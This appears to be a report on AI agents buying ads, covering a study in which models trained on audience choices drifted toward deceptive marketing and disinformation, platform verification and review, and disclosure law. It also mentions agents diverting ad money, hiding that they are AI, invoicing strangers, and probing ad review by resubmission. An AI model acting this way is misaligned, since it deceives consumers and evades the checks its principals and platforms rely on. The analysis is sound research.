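For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote two messages. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 people, who each said what they thought of the messages and picked one. In the simpler version of the training, the model learned to imitate the winning messages. In the other, called text feedback, it also learned to predict what the audience had thought. GPT-4o then checked new messages for false or harmful content. The models had instructions to stay truthful throughout.

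According to the paper's summary, a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, and a 7.5% gain in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. The 6.3% comes from contests between sales pitches, in which nobody bought anything. The trained model's pitch beat the untrained model's about 56% of the time, instead of 50%. The summary also pairs gains and harms from different training runs. The 6.3% comes from the simpler training, and the 14% comes from training with text feedback, which raised the win rate by 5.9 points. For elections, the gain comes from Llama and the harm from Qwen.

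The increases in bad behaviour are relative, and most start from low rates. The table shows the share of messages that GPT-4o flagged before and after training with text feedback.

| Problem | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| False claims in sales pitches | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Populist language in campaign statements | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
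| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Encouraging unsafe behaviour in posts | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |

Nine of the ten rates went up, which suggests a pattern, but the evidence for the 14% rise in deceptive marketing is weak. GPT-4o checked Llama's pitches three times, and in two of those checks it flagged exactly the same share before and after training. Populist language is also a doubtful sign of dishonesty, since a candidate can be both populist and truthful.

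It is also unclear whether competition caused the changes. Qwen's false sales claims rose by 40% to 57%, even though its pitches hardly won more often than before. If winning required more lying, the extra false claims should have come with a clear increase in wins. El and Zou compared the trained models only with untrained ones. A third model, trained on randomly picked messages, would help show whether the audience's choices made the models less honest or any extra training would have.

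El and Zou came closest to a replication in their own second experiment, where they described the simulated people by age, income and similar facts instead of short biographies. False sales claims rose by 18% on average and populist language by 19%. Disinformation in campaign statements didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. The results for sales and populism therefore look more reliable than the others.

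El and Zou also showed pairs of product descriptions to real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%). So what the model learned from simulated customers does appeal to humans. But the test doesn't show that people preferred its versions because of the false claims, or that anyone would have paid for the product.

In chats studied by Hackenburg and colleagues, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and people could hardly tell when the other side was making things up. If an audience responds to false claims as well as it does to true ones, an agent that follows the audience's choices has no reason to avoid falsehood.

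An agent that runs ads can get a similar effect without retraining a model. It can write 50 versions, see which get the most clicks and write more like those, much as Liapakis's agent did with its whiteboard drawings. If one version gets the most clicks because it exaggerates, the next batch will probably exaggerate too. Companies can block some of this training. When El and Zou tried to train one of OpenAI's models on election content, OpenAI's system rejected the job, but they found no comparable limits for sales or social media. Blocking training also wouldn't stop an agent from choosing the drafts that get the most clicks.

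Selling to real customers might make an agent more honest than selling to simulated ones. In one of El and Zou's examples, the trained model advertised a watch case as soft silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone. The simulated customers never received the case, but a real buyer could return it if it wasn't silicone. An agent would learn from that return if it counted sales after refunds, but not if it counted clicks.

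## How ad platforms screen advertisers and what gets through

Meta, Google and other ad platforms check who is paying for an ad, what it contains and where it leads. They built most of these checks to stop scammers, covert political campaigns and careless businesses. The checks reveal very little about whether a person or a model is running the account.

### Who is behind the account

Every Google advertiser will eventually have to complete *advertiser verification*, a platform's check of who is behind an ad account. Google is introducing the requirement gradually, according to its *Advertiser verification*. It may require verification sooner if the ads look suspicious or promote financial services, or if the advertiser uses features that people often misuse. The advertiser answers questions about its organisation and may have to submit documents. Google then shows the advertiser's name and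 location with its ads.

Meta chooses which advertisers to verify based on risk. The risk factors include where the ads run, whether the advertiser has broken rules before and whether scammers favour that type of ad, according to eMarketer's *Meta expands advertiser verification amid scam concerns*. Selected advertisers whose ads reach Thailand must verify who pays for the ads and who benefits from them (Hyde-Carter, 2025, *Verification and Transparency Requirements for Select Advertisers Delivering Ads to Thailand*). Meta publishes both names.

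OpenAI sells ads in ChatGPT, and Quartz (2026) reports that the company opened a self-serve ads manager to American businesses in May. OpenAI's *Ad policies*, updated in November 2026, say the company assesses whether new advertisers are legitimate businesses, a process that may include verification. Advertisers also need a website or public profile that clearly identifies the business.

Verification ties an account to a legal person, meaning a human or an organisation that can sign contracts and be sued. It doesn't show whether that person, an employee or a model chose the ad. If the candle maker passes the check in January and connects an agent in June, customers see the same name before and after. Google may verify an advertiser again after significant changes to an account, but the examples it gives are changes like a new billing address.

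The names of the payer and beneficiary wouldn't necessarily expose an agent that misuses an account either. The hypothetical agent that diverts a company's ad money to a profile it controls would run ads that correctly name the company as the payer and probably also name it, wrongly, as the beneficiary. Still, anyone suspicious of the ads would know which company to ask. Most workers on RentAHuman didn't know that much about the people hiring them.

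An agent without a willing principal would find verification much harder, because it would need to borrow or invent an identity. Google requires its users to be at least 18, a rule presumably aimed at children, and suspends accounts that submit false information.

### Rules for software that buys ads

The platforms mostly deal with automated buying by making the customer responsible for it. Under OpenAI's *Advertising Terms*, a customer is responsible for everything that happens under its API keys and may not mask its identity. If a candle maker's agent publishes a false claim, the candle maker is responsible for it under its contract with OpenAI.

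Meta also normally requires companies that buy ads for several clients to keep each client in a separate account, a rule Medina (2026) restates in *Updating Our Transparency Requirements for Ad-Buying Solutions*. According to its *Developer Policy*, Meta does this to keep track of who is accountable for each client's ads, spending and data. If one agent buys ads for ten shops, separate accounts let Meta trace a bad ad to a single shop.

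Meta goes further and asks agents to identify themselves. In guidelines written for AI tools to read, it tells any agent that uses its advertising API or connector to put its name and version in every request. It also recommends naming the model, and gives "CampaignAgent/2.0 (Claude-Sonnet-4)" as one example. An agent must keep the same name and may not impersonate another.

The names that agents report for themselves could help Meta count purchases by agents or find every account that uses a faulty product. But the guidelines describe no way of checking these names, and they don't cover an agent that clicks through the website as a person would. The name also doesn't show how much the agent decided, because an agent that uploads an ad its principal wrote sends the same name as one that invented the whole campaign.

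An agent can also connect to Meta's system with an access token, a string of characters that replaces the account holder's sign-in, according to Meta's *Get started*. Levitan and Patel suggest that owners require approval for an agent's actions at first and relax that requirement as they gain confidence. The connector also gives access to Meta's log of account changes, so a principal can check what has changed since the agent took over.

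TikTok's description of its connector is the most explicit about autonomy. It defines an AI agent as a system that "executes decisions autonomously" and promotes campaigns that run "without human intervention at every step". The connector offers about 400 tools and requires no developer credentials. The page mentions no extra checks for autonomous use.

Google's verification page, Meta's account of its ad review and OpenAI's ad policies don't mention agents as buyers. OpenAI's *Ad Tools Terms* (2026) define a "Business Agent", but this is an AI representative that talks to an advertiser's customers.

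Ad platforms have also only recently begun to welcome agents. About two months before Meta opened its connector, advertisers began reporting that Meta had shut down their accounts after they linked unapproved AI tools. Jon Loomer wrote in *Meta Ads AI Connectors and Claude* that the shutdowns were likely errors, but was still nervous about using the official connector.

### Automated review

Platforms also check the ad itself. According to Meta's *Introduction to the Advertising Standards*, the company relies mainly on automated tools, which can examine an ad's images, text, targeting and landing page. This review usually finishes within 24 hours, before the ad runs, and Meta may review the ad again later. OpenAI uses language models and other classifiers, and passes some decisions to people, depending on how serious the problem might be and how certain the classification is. An agent could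 therefore write an ad, and another model could approve it, before any person has read it.

Review stops some agents' ads, including the eight that Meta barred in the Free Systems experiment, but it is much better suited to spotting forbidden products and wording than to checking facts. Both companies ban misleading claims, yet software that checks only an ad and its landing page can't verify that a watch case is really silicone. Comparing the ad with the page won't expose a false claim if the agent wrote both, because they will agree.

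Advertisers can also learn something from a rejection about what the software catches. Meta lets advertisers edit a rejected ad and submit it again. A person would probably try this once or twice, while an agent could submit dozens of versions and learn which wording passes. That would put the principal's account at risk, because Meta restricts advertisers that break its rules and OpenAI bans attempts to get around its enforcement.

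When Meta bars one user from advertising, other members of the same account may still be able to advertise. An agent connected through a colleague's login might therefore keep buying ads.

### Labels for AI-made content

Meta's policy *Ads about Social Issues, Elections or Politics* requires advertisers to disclose when these ads contain realistic images, video or audio made with another company's AI tools that show a real person doing something they didn't do, a person who doesn't exist or an event that never happened. Since June 1, 2026, Meta has also used software to detect AI-made media in these ads. It puts the resulting label behind a three-dot menu, where few people are likely to look.

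These labels describe how a picture or recording was made. The rule requires disclosure from a person who illustrates their own political ad with a fabricated image of a crowd, but not from an agent that writes a political ad and adds a genuine photograph.

OpenAI's terms leave the advertiser responsible for any AI disclosure that the law or OpenAI's policies require. The terms also describe tools that can write, translate and adapt ads, including to suit a user's conversation with ChatGPT. Depending on the advertiser's settings, OpenAI can apply the results without showing them to the advertiser first. A person may therefore run the account and set the budget without seeing the final text of the ads.

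### Extra checks on political ads

Political advertisers face stricter identity checks. In many countries, Meta requires them to complete an authorisation process and put a verified "Paid for by" notice on each ad. Meta rejects any political ad it finds without the notice, and adds it to the ad library if it has already run.

Meta counts ads about social issues as political. Google's *Political content* defines American election ads more narrowly, as ads that feature certain candidates, officeholders, parties or ballot measures. An ad that praises universal basic income without mentioning any of these might need authorisation on Meta. It wouldn't count as an election ad on Google, so an agent or a person could run it there without passing the election check.

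India has the strictest rule on that page. Advertisers there generally need a certificate for each election ad from the country's election commission or someone it authorises. The certificate means that someone outside the platform and the campaign has approved the ad, but it doesn't identify who wrote it. OpenAI instead bans political ads, along with all ads from government bodies. TikTok has banned political ads since 2019.

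Meta and Google stopped accepting political ads in the European Union in October 2025. Meta's *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025) attributes the decision to "unworkable requirements" in a new EU law. Google's *Update to Political Content policy (September 2025)* (2025) bars ads by or for political actors unless the ads are purely private or commercial.

Both companies were still out of the market in September 2026, according to Who Targets Me's *The AfD are the biggest winners of the EU's political ad regulation* (2026). Meta's policy still included the ban in late November, with an exception for election authorities that explain how to vote. The European Commission met interested parties on November 4 to review early experience with the law and look for ways to make compliance easier, according to its *Implementation dialogue on the application of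 the Political Advertising Regulation* (2026). The companies may therefore return.

Some political ads have run despite the bans. The Irish Times' *Politician advertisements continue on Meta despite ban introduced last year* (2026) reports that politicians' ads were still appearing in Ireland in September, and that Meta rejected them when somebody pointed them out. A few hundred ads that mentioned German parties ran before the Saxony-Anhalt state election, though Who Targets Me says they reached few people and rarely came from official campaigns. Alliance4Europe's *The Enforcement Gap* (2026) describes systemic failures to enforce the rules during Hungary's April election.

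Google relies partly on advertisers to declare political ads. It gave them until March 31, 2026 to say whether their campaigns contained any. Search Engine Land's *Google contacts advertisers with a mandatory EU political ads deadline* explains that an advertiser can answer "No" once for the whole account, and the answer applies to future campaigns unless somebody changes it. If the candle maker answers "No" and an agent later runs a political ad, the candle maker will already have declared it non-political.

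Who Targets Me argues that the withdrawal also removed one of the few forms of campaigning that the public could trace. German parties and other political groups spent about €14 million on online ads in the three months before the 2025 federal election. The far-right AfD spent only 2.75% of this, so its rivals lost more when the ads stopped. The claim that the withdrawal helped the AfD in Saxony-Anhalt is plausible but hard to prove, especially since experiments in the United States found that political ads had little or no effect. The point about traceability is stronger, because anyone can still pay influencers covertly, and those payments don't appear in an ad library.

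### What ad libraries record

An *ad library* is a public, searchable record of the ads a platform has shown. Meta's covers every ad now running. For political ads, it also shows a spending range, who saw the ad and who was responsible for it, and it keeps the record for seven years. Google's Ads Transparency Center shows an advertiser's ads, when and where they ran, the advertiser's earlier names, and whether Google has removed ads or suspended the account. OpenAI's ad policies don't mention a public library for ads in ChatGPT.

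Researchers can get much more from European data. Meta's library covers American ads while they run, so Edwards (2026) slightly overstates the gap in *Temu spent up to $962 million on ads* by writing that no comparable database exists for the United States. But the United States seems to lack a lasting record of ordinary commercial ads and how many people they reached. An agent's month of candle ads could therefore disappear from public view when the campaign ends.

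Neither Meta nor Google lists the software that placed an ad among the details it makes public. Meta could probably add this for agents that follow its naming guidelines, but the information would be self-reported.

### Scam ads and Meta's response

Scam advertisers are a useful test of these checks because they have a strong incentive to defeat them. Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem* summarises a November 2025 Reuters investigation based on internal documents. Meta had projected that ads for scams and banned goods would bring in about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or roughly $16 billion.

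Meta called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive", according to Which?'s *Leaked Meta documents predicted 10% of its revenue came from scam ads* (2025). A Meta representative later told The Media Leader that the figure included suspicious ads that might not be scams and some legitimate ads that scammers had copied. She said real scams might have made up 3% to 4% of revenue. That would be $5 billion to $7 billion.

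The figures in this dispute measure different things:

| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 10% of 2024 revenue | Meta's internal projection for ads for scams and banned goods |
| 3% to 4% of 2024 revenue | Meta's later estimate for "real scams" |
| 15 billion a day | Meta's internal estimate of how often people see "higher risk" scam ads |
| 159 million in 2025 | Scam ads that Meta removed |

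PPC Land's *Meta removes 134 million scam ads in 2025 amid expanding fraud crisis* (2025) gives the 15 billion figure, and Tech Times' *Meta Launches Major AI Crackdown on Facebook, Instagram Scams* (2026) gives the full-year removal figure. The first counts views and the second counts ads, so subtracting one from the other would not show how many scams got through. Thousands of people may have seen an ad before Meta removed it. A rise in removals could mean better enforcement or more scams.

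BLB&G's *Initial Complaint (Meta Scam Advertisements)* (2026), a law firm's filing from May 2026, repeats the larger figure without the qualification "higher risk", saying that people see 15 billion scam ads a day. It also alleges that Meta knowingly profits from the ads.

Meta says that user reports of scam ads fell by more than half in 15 months. This is better evidence of improvement than the removals, though reports could also fall if scams became more convincing or people gave up reporting them.

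Verified advertisers' share of Meta's ad revenue has also grown, from 55% in 2024 to 70% in 2025, and Meta's target for the end of 2026 is 90%. PPC Land's *Meta deploys AI and law enforcement to fight scams across Facebook, WhatsApp* (2026) reports that the rest would come from businesses Meta considers low-risk. Because the target is a share of revenue, Meta could reach it while leaving many small advertisers unverified. An agent that spends $50 a day on ads for a new candle shop might well be among them.

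According to a second Reuters report, described in Fortune (2025), Meta earned about $18 billion from Chinese advertisers in 2024, including about $3 billion from scams, illegal gambling and other banned ads. Reuters also reported that Meta cracked down on these ads and then abandoned the effort. Meta disputed this and said that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had told staff to redouble their efforts everywhere.

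These figures show that Meta's checks have let through a great many ads that its rules forbid, but they don't measure how many scam ads AI agents bought. Scammers can automate ad buying with ordinary scripts, because submitting a thousand versions of an ad requires no decisions.

### Political ads from hidden buyers

In autumn 2024 a Chinese clothing company bought thousands of Facebook ads for T-shirts about the American election. Many falsely promised that the proceeds would go to Kamala Harris's or Donald Trump's side, according to 404 Media's *Chinese T-Shirt Maker Flooded Facebook with Ads Promising to Donate Money* (2024). Kristofer Goldsmith, who runs a veterans' group that investigates extremism online, found 30 Facebook pages that led to the company's shops. Some gave American addresses that didn't exist, and one address belonged to a New York school.

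Many of the ads lacked the label required for political ads. Meta had caught and deleted some of them, but it let the pages that ran them keep buying ads for months. It deleted hundreds more after 404 Media asked about them. In this case, Meta was weaker at acting against buyers than at spotting bad ads. An agent whose ads Meta rejects one by one could also keep buying, although Meta now verifies more of its advertisers.

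There is no sign that a model made the decisions. One of the shops used AI-generated pictures of people, but the company had offices, staff and job adverts for graphic designers, so it appears to have been an ordinary business that sold shirts dishonestly.

Starting in 2022, the Russian operation Doppelganger copied the websites of newspapers such as Der Spiegel and The Guardian, filled the copies with articles opposing support for Ukraine, and bought Facebook ads that linked to the copies. Meta removed the network that September and estimated its ad spending at about $105,000.

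The Doppelganger ads came back. The EU sanctioned the Social Design Agency, a Moscow company behind the operation, in July 2023, but in January 2025 the research group CheckFirst and its partners reported that Meta had since approved at least 8,000 of the company's political ads. The operation ran them from large numbers of disposable pages, so losing one page had little effect. Internal documents that the US Justice Department released in 2024 show people planning the company's campaigns, which means Doppelganger was bulk automation under human direction.

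### Temu's invented creators

Temu, the Chinese shopping site, is a more recent example of what automation can get through. Its *partnership ads* on Facebook and Instagram start as posts by creators who recommend a product. If Temu approves of a post, it can pay Meta to show the post to more people, and the creator earns a fee or a cut of the sales.

Temu's top creator in Europe is "Ya Lili", who has 183,000 Instagram followers and posts AI-generated videos about things like shower gloves. Edwards reports that she almost certainly doesn't exist. Her Facebook page is called "Must good". People saw her posts more than a billion times in the 16 months to April 2026, and the posts ran in about 225 Temu campaigns a day.

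Online Risk Labs (ORL), a Czech non-profit, collected data from Meta's ad library for the EU and Britain and considers 73 of Temu's top 100 creators likely fakes. It also says that 73% of them had changed their account name at least once. If ORL used name changes to identify fakes, the test was weak, because real people rename accounts too. The other evidence is stronger. Meta had verified the identity of only eight of the 100, one account had changed its name 15 times, and only six were based in the EU or Britain, where the ads ran. ORL's manager thinks that no more than 15% to 20% of the top 100 are real people.

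The $962 million figure is an upper estimate based on how many people saw the ads and what advertisers usually pay. Two advertising experts who checked it for Fortune found it plausible.

Between January and April 2026, the top 100 creators accounted for more than 1.4 million ads, or almost 12,000 a day. People could hardly have approved these one at a time, so software must have handled much of the work. But an agent didn't necessarily run the campaign, because a fixed rule such as "boost every post that sells" could produce the same numbers. The evidence also doesn't show who or what picked the creators.

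It is also unclear whether Temu knew. Rob Leathern, who used to work on ad integrity at Facebook, suggests Temu might be doing this deliberately to get cheaper or better-performing ads. Luke Stillman, a media consultant, thinks the company might be "lazy, not sketchy". Outsiders may also have invented the creators to collect money from Temu. Temu didn't answer Fortune's questions, Meta declined to comment, and Edwards notes that there is no evidence the ads are fraudulent.

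The ads came from 31 official Temu pages, so the payer was never a secret. Knowing who paid doesn't help much here, because people still couldn't easily learn that the woman recommending the glove probably didn't exist. Verifying advertisers does nothing about this unless the platform also verifies creators.

Partnership ads also help invented influencers, who start without an audience, because a brand with a large budget supplies the audience and pays the creator. An agent that ran accounts like Ya Lili's could gain both followers and income, and the brand's name would appear on the ads.

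### What AI companies have caught

Unlike ad platforms, AI companies can see what people ask a model to do. The clearest published example of a model making decisions about promotion is a case Anthropic described in April 2025. A business that sold political influence used Claude to run more than 100 fake accounts on X and Facebook. Claude wrote comments and decided when each account should comment on, like or share other people's posts, based on a personality the operators had given the account.

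The operators of this covert campaign used Claude for more than bulk writing, because they left many small choices to it. But people had chosen the clients, the political aims and the personalities, and Claude's choices served the goal they had set. The accounts sought attention by posting, without buying ads.

OpenAI reported in June 2025 that it had banned accounts linked to a marketing company in the Philippines that had used ChatGPT to produce large numbers of short political comments for TikTok and Facebook. The company also used ChatGPT to suggest themes for the comments, but mostly used it to write them in bulk. Google reported in January 2025 that people running influence operations had used its Gemini model for research, translation and advice on reaching a larger audience.

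Meta's report for the first quarter of 2025 describes a network of fake accounts aimed at Romania that had spent about $177,000 on ads before Meta removed it. The company did not describe a model choosing or buying the ads in any of these four cases. An AI company might also miss such a purchase if it looked only for harmful text, since a request to raise the budget of an approved ad looks the same whether it comes from a covert campaign or a candle shop.

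## What the law requires to be disclosed

Advertising laws deal with three separate facts: that somebody paid for a message, who paid, and that the content or the speaker is artificial. An ad can disclose one of these and hide another. Temu's ads disclosed who paid but didn't disclose that many of the creators were probably invented.

Lawmakers wrote most of these rules for companies, campaigns and influencers. The rules still apply when an agent makes the purchase, because the agent acts for a person or company.

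### That somebody paid

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on deceptive business practices. The FTC's *Guides Concerning Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023) cover promotional messages that consumers are likely to take as the view of someone other than the advertiser. The guides are the agency's interpretation of the law, so to win a case the FTC must still show that a particular post was deceptive.

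A *material connection* is a link between an endorser and a seller that might affect how much weight people give to the endorsement. The law requires the link to be disclosed if a significant minority of the audience doesn't expect it. A doctor who is paid to praise a product on social media has to disclose the payment, because followers may take the post as independent advice. A film star in a television commercial doesn't have to disclose a $1 million fee, because viewers assume that stars get paid.

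Free products, family ties and the chance of winning a prize can count as connections, just as money can. In one of the FTC's examples, a manufacturer sends an expensive lathe to a woodworker who makes videos, hoping for a mention. The programmer who tweeted about an agent's code-checking service in return for a free audit was in much the same position as the woodworker.

The disclosure also has to be hard to miss. A note on the influencer's profile page is not enough, and neither is one that appears only after a click on "more". Even a platform's built-in label can be too easy to miss, for example if it appears for five seconds in small white text on a pale background. An agent that only ticks the platform's "paid partnership" box may therefore not have met the requirement.

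The FTC also considers it deceptive to buy fake followers and use them to impress customers or investors. The RentAHuman jobs that paid $1 per follow are a borderline case, because the followers were real people with real accounts. But a business that showed those follower counts to an investor as proof of its popularity would have trouble defending itself.

Britain's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 is stricter in form. It lists practices that are always unfair, including paying for editorial-style content that promotes a product without making the payment clear. Nobody has to prove that the content changed what people bought. These consumer rules took effect in April 2025. The Competition and Markets Authority can fine a business up to £300,000 or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, without going to court first. The Advertising Standards Authority (ASA),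 the industry's own regulator, also expects ads to be recognisable as ads. It can't impose fines and relies mostly on published rulings.

EU consumer law has a nearly identical ban on hidden paid content. Article 26 of the Digital Services Act also requires online platforms to mark the ads they show and give users a way to declare that their own posts are commercial. When an influencer declares a post commercial, the platform must label it. If the influencer doesn't, the platform may have no way of knowing that the post was paid for.

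### Who paid

American law does little to make commercial sponsors name themselves, because an ad for a product usually makes it obvious who benefits. Endorsers have to make clear the nature of their connection to the advertiser, but they don't have to give all the details.

The EU requires more. Under Article 26, a platform must show on whose behalf an ad appears, who paid for it if that was someone else, and the main reasons why the user is seeing it. Article 39 makes the largest platforms keep each ad in a public library until a year after it last ran. The library must also include influencer posts that their creators declared as commercial. It is least useful against covert campaigns because it leaves out undeclared posts.

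Researchers could study Temu's creators only because of these rules. (The act is an EU law passed after Britain left the EU, although Edwards writes that it covers Britain too.) Online Risk Labs has since asked the EU regulator responsible for the act to assess the risks these accounts pose.

The sponsor's name matters more for political messages, because viewers can't tell from a video about grocery prices who wants them to watch it. The FTC's guides cover products, services, brands, companies and industries, but not candidates or policies. Federal election law requires a "paid for by" notice on many paid ads that call for a candidate's election or defeat or ask for campaign donations. Since 2023, the requirement has clearly covered paid placements on websites and apps. Campaigns must report what they pay influencers, but the Federal Election Commission has not clearly required a notice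 on the influencer's own post. The "Drew" videos about the cost of living fall further outside the rules if they never mention a candidate.

Federal law also bans foreign nationals from spending on American elections, directly or through someone else. An AI agent has no nationality, so the ban depends on whose money the agent spends and which people take part in the decision. The ban generally doesn't cover issue ads that don't mention elections. A foreign principal could therefore have an agent buy ads praising universal basic income without breaking this law.

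The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2024) covers political advertising and has applied in full since October 10, 2025. The European Commission says political ads must carry a clear label and information about who paid and how much. A notice must also name the related election or referendum and any targeting techniques, according to Mondaq, a site that publishes law firms' articles. Osborne Clarke (2025) note that the regulation applies wherever the sponsor is based, so an American company's agent would have to comply when its political ads run in France. In the three months before an election, sponsors from outside the EU mostly can't buy political ads at all.

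Meta and Google stopped selling political ads in the EU because of this regulation, so few people will see its labels on the two companies' services. In Britain, the Elections Act 2022 requires digital campaign material to carry the name and address of whoever is promoting it.

### That the content or the speaker is artificial

New York was the first American state to require labels on AI-made people in commercial ads. Its law took effect on June 9, 2026, and covers any *synthetic performer*, a fabricated human likeness that doesn't depict a real person. It applies to every company whose ads reach New Yorkers, according to Crowell & Moring's *Synthetic Performers, Real Consequences* (2026). The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one, trivial amounts for a company of Temu's size.

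Croke Fairchild's *New York’s Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law is Now in Effect* (2026) explains that an ad with a synthetic performer needs a disclosure whether or not it is misleading. Even an accurate candle ad needs one if the woman lighting the candle is AI-generated. ArentFox Schiff's *AI Actors, Real Penalties* notes that no other state has such a law yet, though California is considering one.

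Elsewhere in the country, an ad with an invented influencer can still be illegal because of what the influencer claims. The FTC counts a message as an endorsement even if the endorser only appears to be a person, and anyone an ad presents as a user of a product must have used it. A 2024 FTC rule also bans testimonials from consumers who don't exist. If Ya Lili "loves" a shower glove, adding the word "ad" doesn't fix the problem, because she doesn't exist and can't have used it.

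State *bot-disclosure laws* cover bots that communicate with people, rather than images. California's 2018 law makes it illegal to use a bot to mislead someone about its artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote. Clearly disclosing the bot is enough to comply. Maine requires businesses to disclose a chatbot that a reasonable consumer might take for a human. Utah has a narrower disclosure duty that can apply when a customer asks whether they are dealing with a bot.

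A person's knowledge or intent can matter a great deal under these laws. California's law requires an intent to mislead, and New York's applies only if the business has actual knowledge of the synthetic performer, according to Recording Law's *New York's Synthetic Performer AI Ad Law Takes Effect* (2026). Suppose the candle maker's agent generates a smiling customer for an ad and the owner never opens the file. A court might decide that the business knew what its software had done. If the court decided otherwise, the law would give owners the wrong incentive, because those who check less would face less risk.

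Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has no such condition. Since August 2, 2026, it has imposed several duties that matter for advertising:

- Companies that provide AI systems must design them so that people know when they are dealing with an AI.
- The same companies must put machine-readable marks in AI-made text, images, audio and video.
- Businesses that use AI to make *deepfakes*, realistic content that would falsely seem authentic, must label them visibly.
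- Businesses must label AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, but it was not the general delay that many people took it for. Ropes & Gray explain that it gave Article 50 only one extension, which allowed generative systems already on the market before August until December 2 to start marking their output. That date has passed, so all of Article 50's transparency duties now apply. National authorities do most of the enforcement, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

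In July, the European Commission (2026) published guidelines on how it interprets the article. Under these guidelines, an agent that negotiates, books, buys or handles correspondence must disclose that it is artificial and identify the person it acts for. An email from an agent could carry an AI label at the top, but a line in the terms and conditions is not enough, and neither is calling the sender an "assistant". The article itself mentions only telling people that they are dealing with an AI, so a court could disagree with the Commission that an agent must also identify the person it acts for.

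Luna, the shop agent, didn't tell job applicants it was an AI. In Europe, that would have broken this rule, and whoever provided Luna as a product or put it into service under their own name would have been at fault.

The European Commission also says that a video of an invented person can count as a deepfake if such a person could plausibly exist, even if they resemble no one in particular and nobody meant to deceive. A realistic synthetic influencer who tests a sponsored product needs a full label, without the lighter treatment the law gives to art and satire. So does an AI-made picture that makes a product look better than it is.

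It is less clear who would have to label Temu's ads. The duty falls on the business that used AI to make the content. A company that commissions an ad without controlling how the agency uses AI isn't responsible for the label, and neither is a platform that only shows the ad. If outsiders invented Ya Lili and Temu only paid to spread the posts, the outsiders were responsible for labelling them. Edwards reports that 47 of Temu's top 100 creators were based in Russia or China, where a European authority would struggle to collect a fine. Stuart Lester, an advertising lawyer in London, told Edwards that presenting fake accounts as real people is "misleading on many levels" and would certainly be misleading under British law.

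Ordinary ad copy is mostly exempt from the labelling rule for text. An agent advertising a candle can write that it "smells of oranges" without a label. But the European Commission excludes claims about health, consumer safety and sustainability from the exemption for ads, so a claim that the candle is better for the environment may need a label.

Britain does not generally require advertisers to label AI-made ads. The ASA says its rules apply however an ad is made, and that advertisers must disclose their use of AI when leaving it out would mislead people. An undisclosed AI-generated sunset behind a real candle is probably fine, but an undisclosed AI-generated customer who describes how the candle helped her sleep probably isn't.

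### An agent pays $200 for praise

Suppose the candle maker's only instruction to its agent is to raise sales. The agent emails an influencer, offers $200 for a post that praises the candle, and pays when the post appears. It never asks for a label and the influencer doesn't add one. The influencer is a real person with followers in New York, Paris and London.

Under American law, the candle maker is liable for failing to disclose a material connection. The FTC doesn't need to show that the owner knew about the deal. It expects advertisers to tell endorsers to disclose payments, to monitor their posts, and to act when they don't comply. The candle maker did none of this. Doing all three would have lowered the risk but not guaranteed protection. The influencer may also be liable for publishing the endorsement without disclosing the payment.

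It is harder to say whether the company that supplied the agent is liable. According to the FTC, advertising agencies and similar intermediaries may be liable if they hire and direct endorsers who fail to disclose payments. A service like Influur's Pulse 2.0, which contacts and pays creators for record labels, looks a lot like an agency. A company looks much less like one if it only supplied a general-purpose model and didn't know about the candle.

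In the EU, the candle maker and the influencer are both liable under consumer law for passing off paid content as an ordinary opinion, assuming the influencer does this as a business. If the agent's email to the influencer didn't reveal that it came from an AI acting for the candle maker, the agent's provider may also have broken Article 50 of the AI Act. The post needs no AI label because a real person made it without AI, and the followers aren't entitled to know that an agent made the offer.

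In Britain, the 2024 act again applies to both the candle maker and the influencer, because the payment was hidden. The ASA would normally hold both responsible too. It treats a post as an ad when a brand has paid for it and had some control over the content. Asking for praise probably counts as control.

The vague instruction doesn't excuse the candle maker in any of the three places. The law treats the agent as software, so it can't be liable itself, and the owner chose to give it money and a goal. Similarly, since January 2026, someone sued in California who developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

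Regulators are unlikely to notice a single unlabeled $200 post, but the risk grows when an agent makes the same deal with five hundred influencers. The owner can easily avoid this risk by telling the agent to make a clear label a condition of payment. Software can then check for the label before paying.

If the influencer were AI-generated, New York's law and the EU's deepfake rule would also apply, and any claim to have used the candle would be false. If the $200 bought praise for a candidate instead of a candle, the FTC's guides would no longer apply. The post would probably have to name its sponsor in the EU but might need no notice in the United States.

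### Making developers pay

These laws mostly pursue the business that advertises. Some members of Congress want the companies that build AI models to be liable too.

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers for harm caused by a defective design or a failure to warn. A newer discussion draft, the SAFE AI Act, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Neither is law, and supporters will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed before the new Congress starts in January 2027.

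Neither proposal is about advertising, and neither would much affect the $200 post, because a follower who bought a disappointing candle has lost too little to sue over. The proposals could matter more for the invoices that Bottleneck Labs' agents sent to strangers. The recipients were third parties, and nobody at the lab had asked for the invoices. At present, a recipient who paid would most naturally make a claim against the lab. Under the SAFE AI Act draft, they might also have a claim against the model's developer.

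The main argument for this is that developers are often in the best position to prevent the harm. One change in training could stop a model from billing strangers in every business that uses it, while thousands of small owners would each have to anticipate the problem. Developers would also have a financial reason to look for such behaviour before release.

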